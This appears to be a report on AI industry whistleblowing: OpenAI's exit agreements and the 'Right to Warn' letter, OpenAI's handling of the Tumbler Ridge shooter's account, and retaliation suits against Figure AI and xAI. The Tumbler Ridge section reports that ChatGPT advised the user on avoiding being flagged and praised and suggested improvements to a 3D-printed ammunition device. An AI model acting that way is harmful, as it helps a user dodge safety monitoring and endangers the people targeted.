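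OpenAI does seem to have released former employees from the agreement, though its emails didn't always say so clearly. The blogger thezvi collected recipients' accounts in *OpenAI #8*. Some of the emails said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than ending it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had left years earlier, noticed that his email let him criticise OpenAI but not mention that the agreement had existed, so he wrote back and got permission. Piper kept in touch with about half a dozen former employees, who all told her that OpenAI had released them. She believed that the exception for mutual agreements covered Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI, which would mean that some of the people who knew the most were still bound.

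OpenAI was less definite about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that "we don't expect that to change". The statement did not promise equal prices in future, and it did not address how much former employees could sell. CNBC found that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

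### The letter of 4 June

Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit papers. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecasting, and in 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. He resigned in April 2024, prepared to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*. OpenAI's reversal in May let him keep the equity.

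Kokotajlo then helped to organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which 13 people signed. Seven gave their names: the former OpenAI employees Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who was still at Google DeepMind. The other six signed anonymously: two former OpenAI employees and all four signatories who still worked there. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

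The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explained which kinds of information each principle covers.

| | What the company would promise | Information covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to hinder vested benefits because of it | Public facts and personal opinions |
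| 2 | To provide a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Confidential information related to the concern |
| 3 | To support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets | Confidential information related to the concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property |
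| 4 | Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to the concern |

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle in May. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. She also said staff had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. In the remarks the New York Times quoted, she did not accept or reject the other three principles. Google declined to comment.

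Some readers wanted the signatories to say more about the dangers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they called the company reckless but offered few details. A commentary published by CASMI, a centre for AI safety research at Northwestern University, argued that they should speak up immediately and accept the consequences. This is a fair criticism of the letter as a warning, but the letter was about the terms on which people could give warnings. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and had signed partly to show that the demand was not only about OpenAI.

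### Whether the law protected such warnings

According to the letter, ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", whereas many AI risks are not yet regulated. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who represented the group without charge, made the same argument, which was largely right about US law in 2024.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet the company's own May launch date. Some employees said the process had been "squeezed". OpenAI answered that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI had promised such testing in its own framework and in voluntary commitments to the White House, but no federal statute required it. An employee who reported the shortened tests to a federal agency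 before the launch would therefore have been reporting a broken promise, which by itself was not the kind of wrongdoing that whistleblower laws were written for.

Securities law did apply to the agreements, however, because a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids companies to impede reports of securities violations to the agency. On 1 July, lawyers for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the SEC, referring to a formal complaint they had already filed. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements barred staff from making such reports and made them waive their right to the rewards the SEC pays informants, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). A contract can break the SEC's rule even if the company has never enforced it, so OpenAI's assurance that it had never taken back equity did not answer the complaint.

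Whistleblower Network News relayed a longer list of statutes from the whistleblowers' law firm, including the Defend Trade Secrets Act. That act protects a person who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. It would not have covered an engineer whose only claim was that a lawful model was dangerous. She might have made her warning a securities matter by arguing that OpenAI had misled its investors about safety, but she would have needed a good lawyer and a fairly specific false statement by the company. California has since passed a law protecting some reports of catastrophic AI risk.

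### The objection from confidentiality

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblowers needed some protection but called the letter a serious error. He argued that disclosing a frontier lab's confidential information could itself be dangerous, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He also predicted that if product teams feared a safety researcher might go public about a launch, they would stop inviting that researcher to meetings, so the people best placed to notice a problem would see less. Achiam would have supported a narrower demand, limited to discussing risks without revealing confidential material.

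Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues there had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her example answers only part of Achiam's objection. Employees are expected to raise objections in such meetings, but Achiam worried mainly about what happens to confidential information afterwards.

Saunders offered a better reply by separating trade secrets, which would help someone copy a system, from other confidential information such as internal discussions. If managers say privately that they do not care whether a model treats people fairly, an outsider who hears of it learns nothing about how to build the model. The third principle would allow staff to disclose that sort of information while protecting the technical secrets that concerned Achiam.

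The fourth principle is harder to defend because it also covers trade secrets. It applies wherever no "adequate" anonymous process exists, and the letter does not specify who decides what counts as adequate. A researcher who was sure of being right could easily conclude that a process had failed because it led to an outcome they disagreed with. thezvi supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He argued that in extreme cases a person should break the rules and accept the consequences.

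Saunders's example suggests a way to narrow the fourth principle. The company gives itself 30 days to say how it will address a concern. The employee may go to a reporter only if the company misses that deadline, and must share as little confidential information as possible. Both sides can check whether it has done so. Without a deadline, Achiam's fear that employees would disclose confidential information whenever they chose is reasonable.

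### Questions from Washington

Five U.S. senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 with 12 questions and asked for answers by 13 August. The first was whether OpenAI still planned to honour its pledge to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research. Several others dealt with the treatment of staff. The senators asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements, whether it would remove other terms that could penalise critics, such as exclusion from tender offers, and what happened to safety and cybersecurity concerns after employees raised them. They also noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers, and asked whether it did so itself.

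Kwon replied on 31 July, about two weeks early. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV (2024), he said OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except mutual ones. He restated the computing pledge and cited the new Safety and Security Committee. The report mentions no answer on tender offers. Altman wrote on social media that OpenAI was working with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, to give it early access to the next major model. In August, two more members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, asked OpenAI to clarify its answers, including those about the new reporting line for employees, according to a report on CapEdge.

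Senator Charles Grassley followed up the SEC complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked for copies of the revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, and the number of times employees had asked the company for permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The last question was important because requiring employees to ask permission can be enough to stop them reporting to regulators. He set a deadline of 15 August, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. The SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether it has received a whistleblower's submission (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024). No public finding appears to have followed, so it remains unproven that the agreements broke the law.

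### What became of the commitments

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in late May 2024, shortly after the dispute over the exit agreements, and asked it to review the company's processes. Altman, the chief executive, was a member, as The Decoder noted, so an employee who brought the committee a complaint about Altman's decisions would have been complaining partly to him. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, and Altman left. The committee still exists in 2026, but outsiders cannot tell how many safety concerns Compliance has sent it.

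The outcome is clearest for the reporting policy, because OpenAI published it and the January 2026 version is still in force. Its anonymous line and its permission to go to regulators cover much of the second principle, though under the letter's proposal concerns would also reach the board and an independent organisation. The policy does not adopt the fourth principle. No one could apply Saunders's test to the policy, because its deadlines do not cover safety concerns.

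The computing pledge is the hardest to judge. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the Superalignment team's work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to that and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity. Five of them said the shortage grew worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed from the team, also said the company broke the pledge.

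One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. If it promised 20 per cent in each of the four years, the team should have received 20 units a year. If it promised 20 per cent in total, spread evenly, the team should have received 5 units a year. OpenAI could also have provided 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the last. If the promise allowed this, OpenAI could not have broken it in the ten months before it dissolved the team. The sources' evidence shows a breach only if the promise was for 20 per cent every year. But if OpenAI planned to deliver most of the computing power later, it is strange that it rejected the team's requests and then disbanded it.

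The pledge was also based only on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it shrank as a share of the total as OpenAI acquired more. If capacity grew tenfold, 5 units a year would be 0.5 per cent of the total.

OpenAI changed the terms when it restated the pledge in the summer of 2024. Bloomberg paraphrased Kwon as promising 20 per cent for "safety-related research over multiple years". Altman wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July. The original pledge was for research on controlling superintelligent systems, while company-wide "safety efforts" could include routine testing of a chatbot before its release. If Altman meant 20 per cent of all current computing power, the new promise was also far larger than the old one. Many of the people who might have used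 the computing power for its original purpose were leaving. Fortune (2024) named eight more departures by late August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the pledge since then or published figures that would let anyone check it. The pledge's original four-year period ends in July 2027.

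## The Tumbler Ridge account: when OpenAI staff debated calling the police

In June 2025, OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence. The company banned the user's account but did not contact the police.

About eight months later, on 10 February 2026, that user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, carried out one of the worst mass shootings in Canadian history. She killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. According to the B.C. government (2026), the attack at the school wounded another 27 people.

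### What happened in June 2025

The Wall Street Journal revealed the debate inside OpenAI later in February 2026, citing anonymous sources. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police. Some urged the company to do so, but management decided against it.

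OpenAI confirmed the outline on 20 February. It said it had considered referring the account to law enforcement but found that the activity did not meet its threshold, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting. In a letter to Canadian ministers, Ann O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers assessed the account after the automated flag. The company decided that the user had broken its usage policies but that the account did not warrant a referral to the police.

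These employees were judging a customer rather than OpenAI, so their discussion was not quite a safety report. It would have been one if somebody had argued that the company's referral procedure was dangerous. Some staff did argue this at some point. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarises another Wall Street Journal report, about a meeting where staff pushed OpenAI to refer more than its typical 15 to 30 cases a year to the authorities, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. It is unclear whether that meeting came before or after the decision about Van Rootselaar.

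### Who made the decision

Fortune (2026) relayed the Journal's February report differently from The Decoder, writing that the dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and "ultimately decided not to". If that is right, the reviewers made a difficult judgement themselves, but if management decided, it may have overruled the people who knew the account best.

In one of the complaints filed in April 2026, the victims' lawyers allege that a safety team urged OpenAI's management to notify the authorities and that the leadership chose not to (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more complaints followed on 2 September, and these named an executive. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP,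 but that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations and policy, overruled it. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it, which means that the client believes this but does not know it first-hand.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that neither politics nor public relations played a part. Documents could later confirm or refute his denial. In the remarks Bond quoted, Kwon did not say who had made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended a referral. Lehane is not a defendant. The public evidence shows that staff disagreed and that OpenAI did not call the police, but it does not prove who settled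 the disagreement.

### How the rule applied

OpenAI's test in June 2025 was whether the activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). O'Leary's letter used slightly different wording, saying that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Planning is a harder test to meet than risk, because a person can be dangerous without having written down a plan.

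The harm described was plainly serious, so the decision depended on whether it was credible and imminent. Credibility is hard to judge from text because someone who describes a shooting to a chatbot may be writing a story, indulging a fantasy or preparing an attack, and the words can look much the same. One lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". If so, that was the software's classification, and reviewers exist because software often misreads such things. Outsiders would need to read the conversations to judge whether the reviewers got it right. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI refused to share the chat history with the province's government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

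The requirement of imminence was probably the greater obstacle, because the attack was still about eight months away. Even a reviewer who knew that Van Rootselaar would attack a school the following February might have hesitated to call the danger imminent. OpenAI may therefore have applied its rule correctly and still reached a bad result. Requiring imminence is sensible when the decision is whether to send officers to a house that night, but less so when it is whether to tell the police anything at all, since they can do more about a threat when they have months to investigate.

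O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence in a conversation. This suggests that reviewers had previously looked for those details, and that Van Rootselaar's conversations lacked at least one of them.

### Privacy and false alarms

OpenAI defended its caution by arguing that too many police referrals also do harm. Police who arrive unannounced can distress a young person and their family, and passing on conversations intrudes on the user's privacy. People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, including violent thoughts they will never act on. If they expect that a conversation may bring the police, some of those who most need help will stop talking, and ChatGPT will be unable to direct them to help.

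The numbers are another reason for caution. O'Leary wrote of hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI has not published how many of their accounts its reviewers examine for violence. Suppose 300 accounts a year look as worrying as this one did, and one of the 300 users goes on to attack someone. Referring them all would mean 10 to 20 times as many referrals as OpenAI reportedly made, and 299 of them would concern people who were never going to hurt anybody. If the police prevented one in ten of the attacks they were warned about, OpenAI would make 3,000 referrals for each attack prevented. A few of the resulting police visits might end badly, particularly where officers met someone in a mental health crisis.

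This argument is weaker for Van Rootselaar's account than for flagged accounts in general. A dozen people discussed the account, which a company wouldn't arrange for every message about guns, so the case was presumably among the most alarming that reviewers saw that month. Referrals produce fewer false alarms when staff filter the cases more carefully first.

OpenAI's critics can also point out that it had only part of the relevant information. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that police had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. Van Rootselaar had posted online about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters, and she was linked to a simulation of a shopping-mall massacre on the gaming platform Roblox. OpenAI's reviewers may have known none of this. The police knew some of it and could have looked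 for the rest. A referral would have let them compare the conversations with their own records before deciding whether to visit, telephone or do nothing.

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police had released her name. OpenAI had judged her too dangerous to keep as a customer, but it told nobody who could check on her.

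CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) describes two investigations by the magazine Mother Jones. In the conversations the magazine obtained, ChatGPT vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid being flagged. It also called an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later suggested improvements. These exchanges are strong evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards failed, but they are a weak basis for judging the reviewers' decision in June 2025, because the published accounts do not establish that staff had seen any of them by then. It is also uncertain whether a referral would have saved anyone, since the police already knew of concerns about Van Rootselaar's mental health before the attack.

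O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria with outside experts "several months ago", and that under its new protocol it would refer the account if it discovered it today. She did not say exactly when each change took effect. If the important ones came before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence, and by its own statement it would then have referred this one to the police. This criticism does not depend on hindsight, because any company that relaxes such a threshold should expect some accounts that recently fell just short of it to meet the new one.

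### The new rules

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February. Afterwards he said that ministers were disappointed to hear of "no substantial new safety measures", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The Logic reported that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not do so very quickly. O'Leary's letter listing OpenAI's commitments came two days after the meeting. Some of the changes it described were already under way, but pressure from ministers evidently produced others. For example, she wrote that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police at the ministers' request.

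Solomon then asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether the RCMP should see it, which the company had not offered to do. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported the request on 5 March. OpenAI does not appear to have published a result.

In April Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police when OpenAI first flagged the account. On 28 April OpenAI described its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag conversations, which trained staff then read in context. They escalate the most serious cases for deeper investigation using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

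That is almost the same wording as the June 2025 test, but OpenAI has changed how its reviewers interpret it. They no longer need to find a stated target, means and timing. The company says it would now make the opposite decision about the same conversations. Reading the rule therefore tells outsiders little about how OpenAI applies it. To learn that, they would need figures on referrals or a sample of decided cases.

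| What OpenAI promised in February 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| More flexible criteria for referral, refined further with Canadian experts | OpenAI described the criteria in April but gave no number of referrals |
| Direct contacts with Canadian police | The police could confirm this, but do not appear to have done so publicly |
| Local sources of help for users in distress | Anyone can test this by using ChatGPT |
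| Better detection of banned users who return | Only OpenAI can see how many it misses |
| Transparency about its reports to the police | OpenAI published a description of the process in April, without figures |

No outside body appears to have checked whether the new criteria work as OpenAI says. O'Leary's claim that the company would now refer the account is particularly hard to test, because everyone who reads those conversations today knows what happened next. In a fairer test, reviewers would judge them alongside similar conversations from users who harmed nobody, without knowing which were which. This would also show how many harmless users the reviewers would refer to the police under the new criteria.

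Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to leaving such checks to the company. He told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems "are the same people who make money from it" and argued that the law should require companies to report violent threats.

### Lawsuits and inquiries

Cia Edmonds filed the first civil claim on 9 March 2026, suing OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia on behalf of herself and her two daughters, according to IBTimes UK. One daughter, 12-year-old Maya Gebala, had suffered catastrophic injuries at the school. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. The 30 complaints filed in September came from people who had been present at the shooting, including students and teachers. British Columbia's premier at the time, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation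 (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

The province announced its own suit in California on 21 September, but it may struggle to win. Lee (2026), a lawyer, called the legal theory new and the obstacles real in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, a commentary written while the province was still preparing its case. Sharma also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Her party has since lost power, and in November she called on the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to confirm that his government would continue the suit.

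British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses and whether those responses could influence behaviour. The commissioner's office asked OpenAI for information after the shooting and says the company did not comply. It opened the investigation in June, and in September it ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation does not focus on why OpenAI did not report the account to the police, so the public is more likely to learn from the lawsuits what the reviewers recommended and who, if anyone, turned them down.

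## Retaliation claims in court: Figure AI and xAI

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits came from people outside OpenAI who had suffered harm, but employees can also sue if they believe a company punished them for reporting a safety problem. Robert Gruendel sued the robot maker Figure AI in November 2025, and Devin Kim sued Elon Musk's xAI in June 2026. Both engineers say their employer dismissed them in September 2025 for warning about its products. No court appears to have decided whether either man is right, so most of what outsiders know about the dismissals comes from the men's own legal complaints.

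### What Gruendel says happened at Figure

Figure makes humanoid robots, first for factories and warehouses and more recently for homes. Gruendel had worked on robot safety for more than 20 years when he started there on 7 October 2024, according to Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (2025). He became head of product safety. On 21 November 2025 he sued Figure in a federal court in California, accusing the company of dismissing his concerns because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025)).

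Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports what he says happened next. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved a safety plan he had drawn up but told him they disliked written product requirements. He replied that this was abnormal in machinery safety. Early in 2025 Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. Gruendel wrote a second plan and held a meeting about it, but Adcock did not attend. He then sent Adcock a shorter version and got no answer.

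In July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. He says it moved at "super-human speed" and struck with 20 times the force at which people begin to feel pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

Factories often have machines that can kill someone, and they normally put fences around them. The test result matters because Gruendel also alleges that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. He says one robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. According to Kalil, Gruendel also alleges that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. A fence would not solve the problem in a home, where a robot has to work near people.

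The day after the test, Figure's vice-president of growth told Gruendel he was getting a $10,000-a-year raise and praised his "continued growth and impact". Kalil dates this praise to 29 July. Gruendel then wrote to Adcock on Slack, the company's messaging service, that the robot could permanently injure people. He says Adcock ignored the message, so he told Edelberg that Figure had to move staff away from the robots immediately. He also pressed for an emergency stop button. He says Figure helped with this work at first but later more or less abandoned it. Another safety feature was removed because an engineer disliked how it looked.

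Gruendel also alleges that Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had prepared for a presentation to two prospective investors. He says this happened in the same month that Figure closed a large investment round, as Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. Gruendel had warned executives that downgrading the plan could look fraudulent. Whether it was fraudulent depends partly on the dates. If Figure cut the plan before the investors paid, they may have relied on a plan that no longer existed. If Figure cut it afterwards, Gruendel's lawyers would need evidence that the company had never meant to carry it out, since companies can change their plans for honest reasons.

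Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. He says the company cited a change in business direction. After he sued, a spokesperson told CNBC that Figure had dismissed him for "poor performance" and would "thoroughly discredit" his allegations in court.

### How an employee proves retaliation

Gruendel sued in federal court, but his claims rest on California law. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's analysis, identifies three of these claims. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against employees who disclose information they reasonably believe shows a violation of law. Section 98.6 protects employees who complain internally about working conditions. The third claim, wrongful termination in violation of public policy, comes from court decisions and covers people dismissed for upholding an important public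 interest such as workplace safety.

An employee who relies on section 1102.5 must prove three things, the first of which is a protected disclosure. A report to a manager can qualify, even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so a Californian engineer does not have to go to a regulator first. The employee must reasonably believe that the report reveals a violation of the law, but need not be right. An engineer who warns of a danger that no law addresses may have no protection under this section. The signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter complained about this gap.

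The second is a punishment. Dismissal obviously counts, and so can a demotion.

The third is a causal link between the two. Under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, the employee must show that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the punishment, though it need not have been the only or main one. Direct proof is rare because few managers write down that they are dismissing someone for raising a concern. Lawyers therefore rely on timing, changes in how the company treated the employee, and inconsistent explanations.

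If the employee proves all this, the employer can still win by showing, with "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for a legitimate reason. That is a higher standard than the employee has to meet. The California Supreme Court confirmed in 2022, in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*, that this test applies to claims under section 1102.5. If a jury accepts that a warning contributed to a dismissal, but thinks it 60 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway, the company should lose, because 60 per cent is well short of clear and convincing. It would win under the ordinary "more likely than not" standard.

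Under Section 98.6, the court also presumes retaliation if the employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, unless the employer rebuts the presumption.

### Gruendel's claim under this test

If Gruendel's account is accurate, he has a strong case on the first two points. He warned his superiors in writing that a machine could badly injure employees working beside it. Workplace safety is already heavily regulated, so he can plausibly say he believed Figure was breaking the law. Nobody disputes that Figure dismissed him.

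The causal link is harder to prove. Only 35 days passed between the praise of 29 July and the dismissal, and Gruendel says he sent his most serious warnings in that period. DDG calls this timing central to his claims. But Gruendel worked at Figure for less than 11 months and says he raised concerns throughout, so a dismissal at any point would probably have come within 90 days of a complaint. The same is true of almost anyone whose job is to find hazards, so the timing is weaker evidence in a head of safety's case than it first appears.

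The raise is better evidence. If Figure already thought in late July that Gruendel was performing badly, it is odd that a vice-president gave him more money and praised his "consistent effort". Figure would have to show that his work deteriorated sharply in five weeks, or that the vice-president did not know how poor it was. According to Gizmodo, the same vice-president later dismissed him. Figure could argue that someone who had just rewarded Gruendel is unlikely to have held a grudge against him. Gruendel can answer that the warnings about the force test came between the raise and the dismissal, and that they explain the change.

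Figure's two explanations may also help Gruendel's case. A change in business direction means the company no longer needs the job, while poor performance means it wants someone else to do it. Both can be true, and managers sometimes give a vague reason to spare an employee's feelings. But a company that intends to put powerful machines in people's homes would ordinarily need more product safety work, so Figure will have to explain what change of direction made Gruendel's job unnecessary.

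Figure's best defence is probably that Gruendel did his job badly in some way other than raising unwelcome concerns. He may have missed deadlines, designed tests poorly or demanded precautions that no competent specialist would require. The last would be difficult to argue, because a head of safety mostly produces warnings and requirements, and an executive who calls his work poor may only mean that he produced too many of them. Figure would need examples that an independent robotics engineer would also call bad work, preferably from before the dispute.

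Figure can also cite a LinkedIn post from 30 June 2025, in which Gruendel wrote about the company's "safety-forward approach" and said it had designed what he believed was the safest lithium-ion battery on the humanoid robot market. The post slightly weakens his broader claim that executives treated safety as an obstacle. It does not conflict with his warnings about the robot's force, because it was about a battery and predates the July test.

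If his allegations are true, Gruendel would probably prove that his warnings contributed to his dismissal, and Figure would need good records of poor performance to defeat the claim. A few documents could change that assessment. If Figure had criticized his work in writing in June, for example, the July raise would look like a mistake or a formality.

### What Kim says happened at xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its first engineers. He later led work on research tools for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text, when developers shape how it behaves. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026, as Berg (2026) reported in *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

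Kim says he repeatedly complained to his superiors, chiefly xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, his supervisor, that the company was neglecting the safety of its chatbot Grok. He alleges that this neglect "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from encouraging discrimination to helping people obtain weapons of mass destruction. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that Kim does not blame Musk, who he says expected proper safety testing. He alleges that Ba defied Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted.

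Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* quotes more of the complaint. Kim alleges that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than a poorly performing one, and that Musk had to intervene. He also accuses Ba of trying to misrepresent measurements of the Grok Code 1 model to avoid an audit that European Union rules required. After Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts in July 2025, Kim worked on re-evaluating its political bias. xAI apologised for the posts at the time and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users.

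In mid-September 2025, Kim was due to present his safety findings and recommendations to the company's leadership. Kim says that before he could, Ba called him into his office and told him they should go their separate ways. Kim claims retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. He wants damages and a declaration that the companies broke the state's whistleblower protections. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when the first reports appeared. Ba had left xAI in February 2026, before those reports.

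Kim may have more trouble than Gruendel with the first part of the test. Section 1102.5 covers violations of state and federal law and local rules, so his complaint about evading a European audit may not count by itself, although misrepresenting the measurements could also break American law. Kim also warned that Grok might one day help someone build a weapon, but xAI's lawyers can argue that he was predicting a violation rather than disclosing one. His complaints about discrimination fit existing law more closely. California's law on frontier developers, which protects some reports of catastrophic risk, took effect in January 2026, after xAI had dismissed him.

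In Kim's account, the causal link looks stronger because the dismissal came just before a planned safety presentation, which suggests that somebody did not want the leadership to hear it. xAI could rebut this by showing that Ba had decided earlier or did not know about the presentation. It could also argue that the dismissal resulted from an ordinary disagreement between a manager and a senior engineer. Musk's support for safety testing, if Kim describes it correctly, would not excuse the company, because an employer is generally responsible for what its managers do in their jobs.

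### What a lawsuit can bring out

A complaint does not prove its allegations. The plaintiff's lawyers write it, choose the facts and leave out whatever helps the other side. If a judge refuses to dismiss a case early on, that is not evidence that the allegations are true, because at that stage the judge assumes they are and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. Both men also have their own interests. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, shortly before he sued, and he filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, when bad publicity could do the most damage. Outsiders can infer something from this about why he chose that date, but little about whether Ba said what Kim alleges.

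Some allegations deserve more weight than others, even at this stage. Gruendel describes messages on Figure's own system, and a lawyer would be foolish to invent or misquote them because Figure can produce the originals. Kim's account of Ba's remarks may depend on two people's memories of a conversation. Grok's posts about Hitler were public and support Kim's claim that the model had a serious problem, but they don't show why xAI dismissed him.

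In an internal review, the company decides which documents to read, whom to interview and what to publish. During the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Lawyers can also summon people who have left the company, such as Ba.

| Allegation or defence | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| The Figure 02 could fracture a skull | Data from the July test and Gruendel's calculation |
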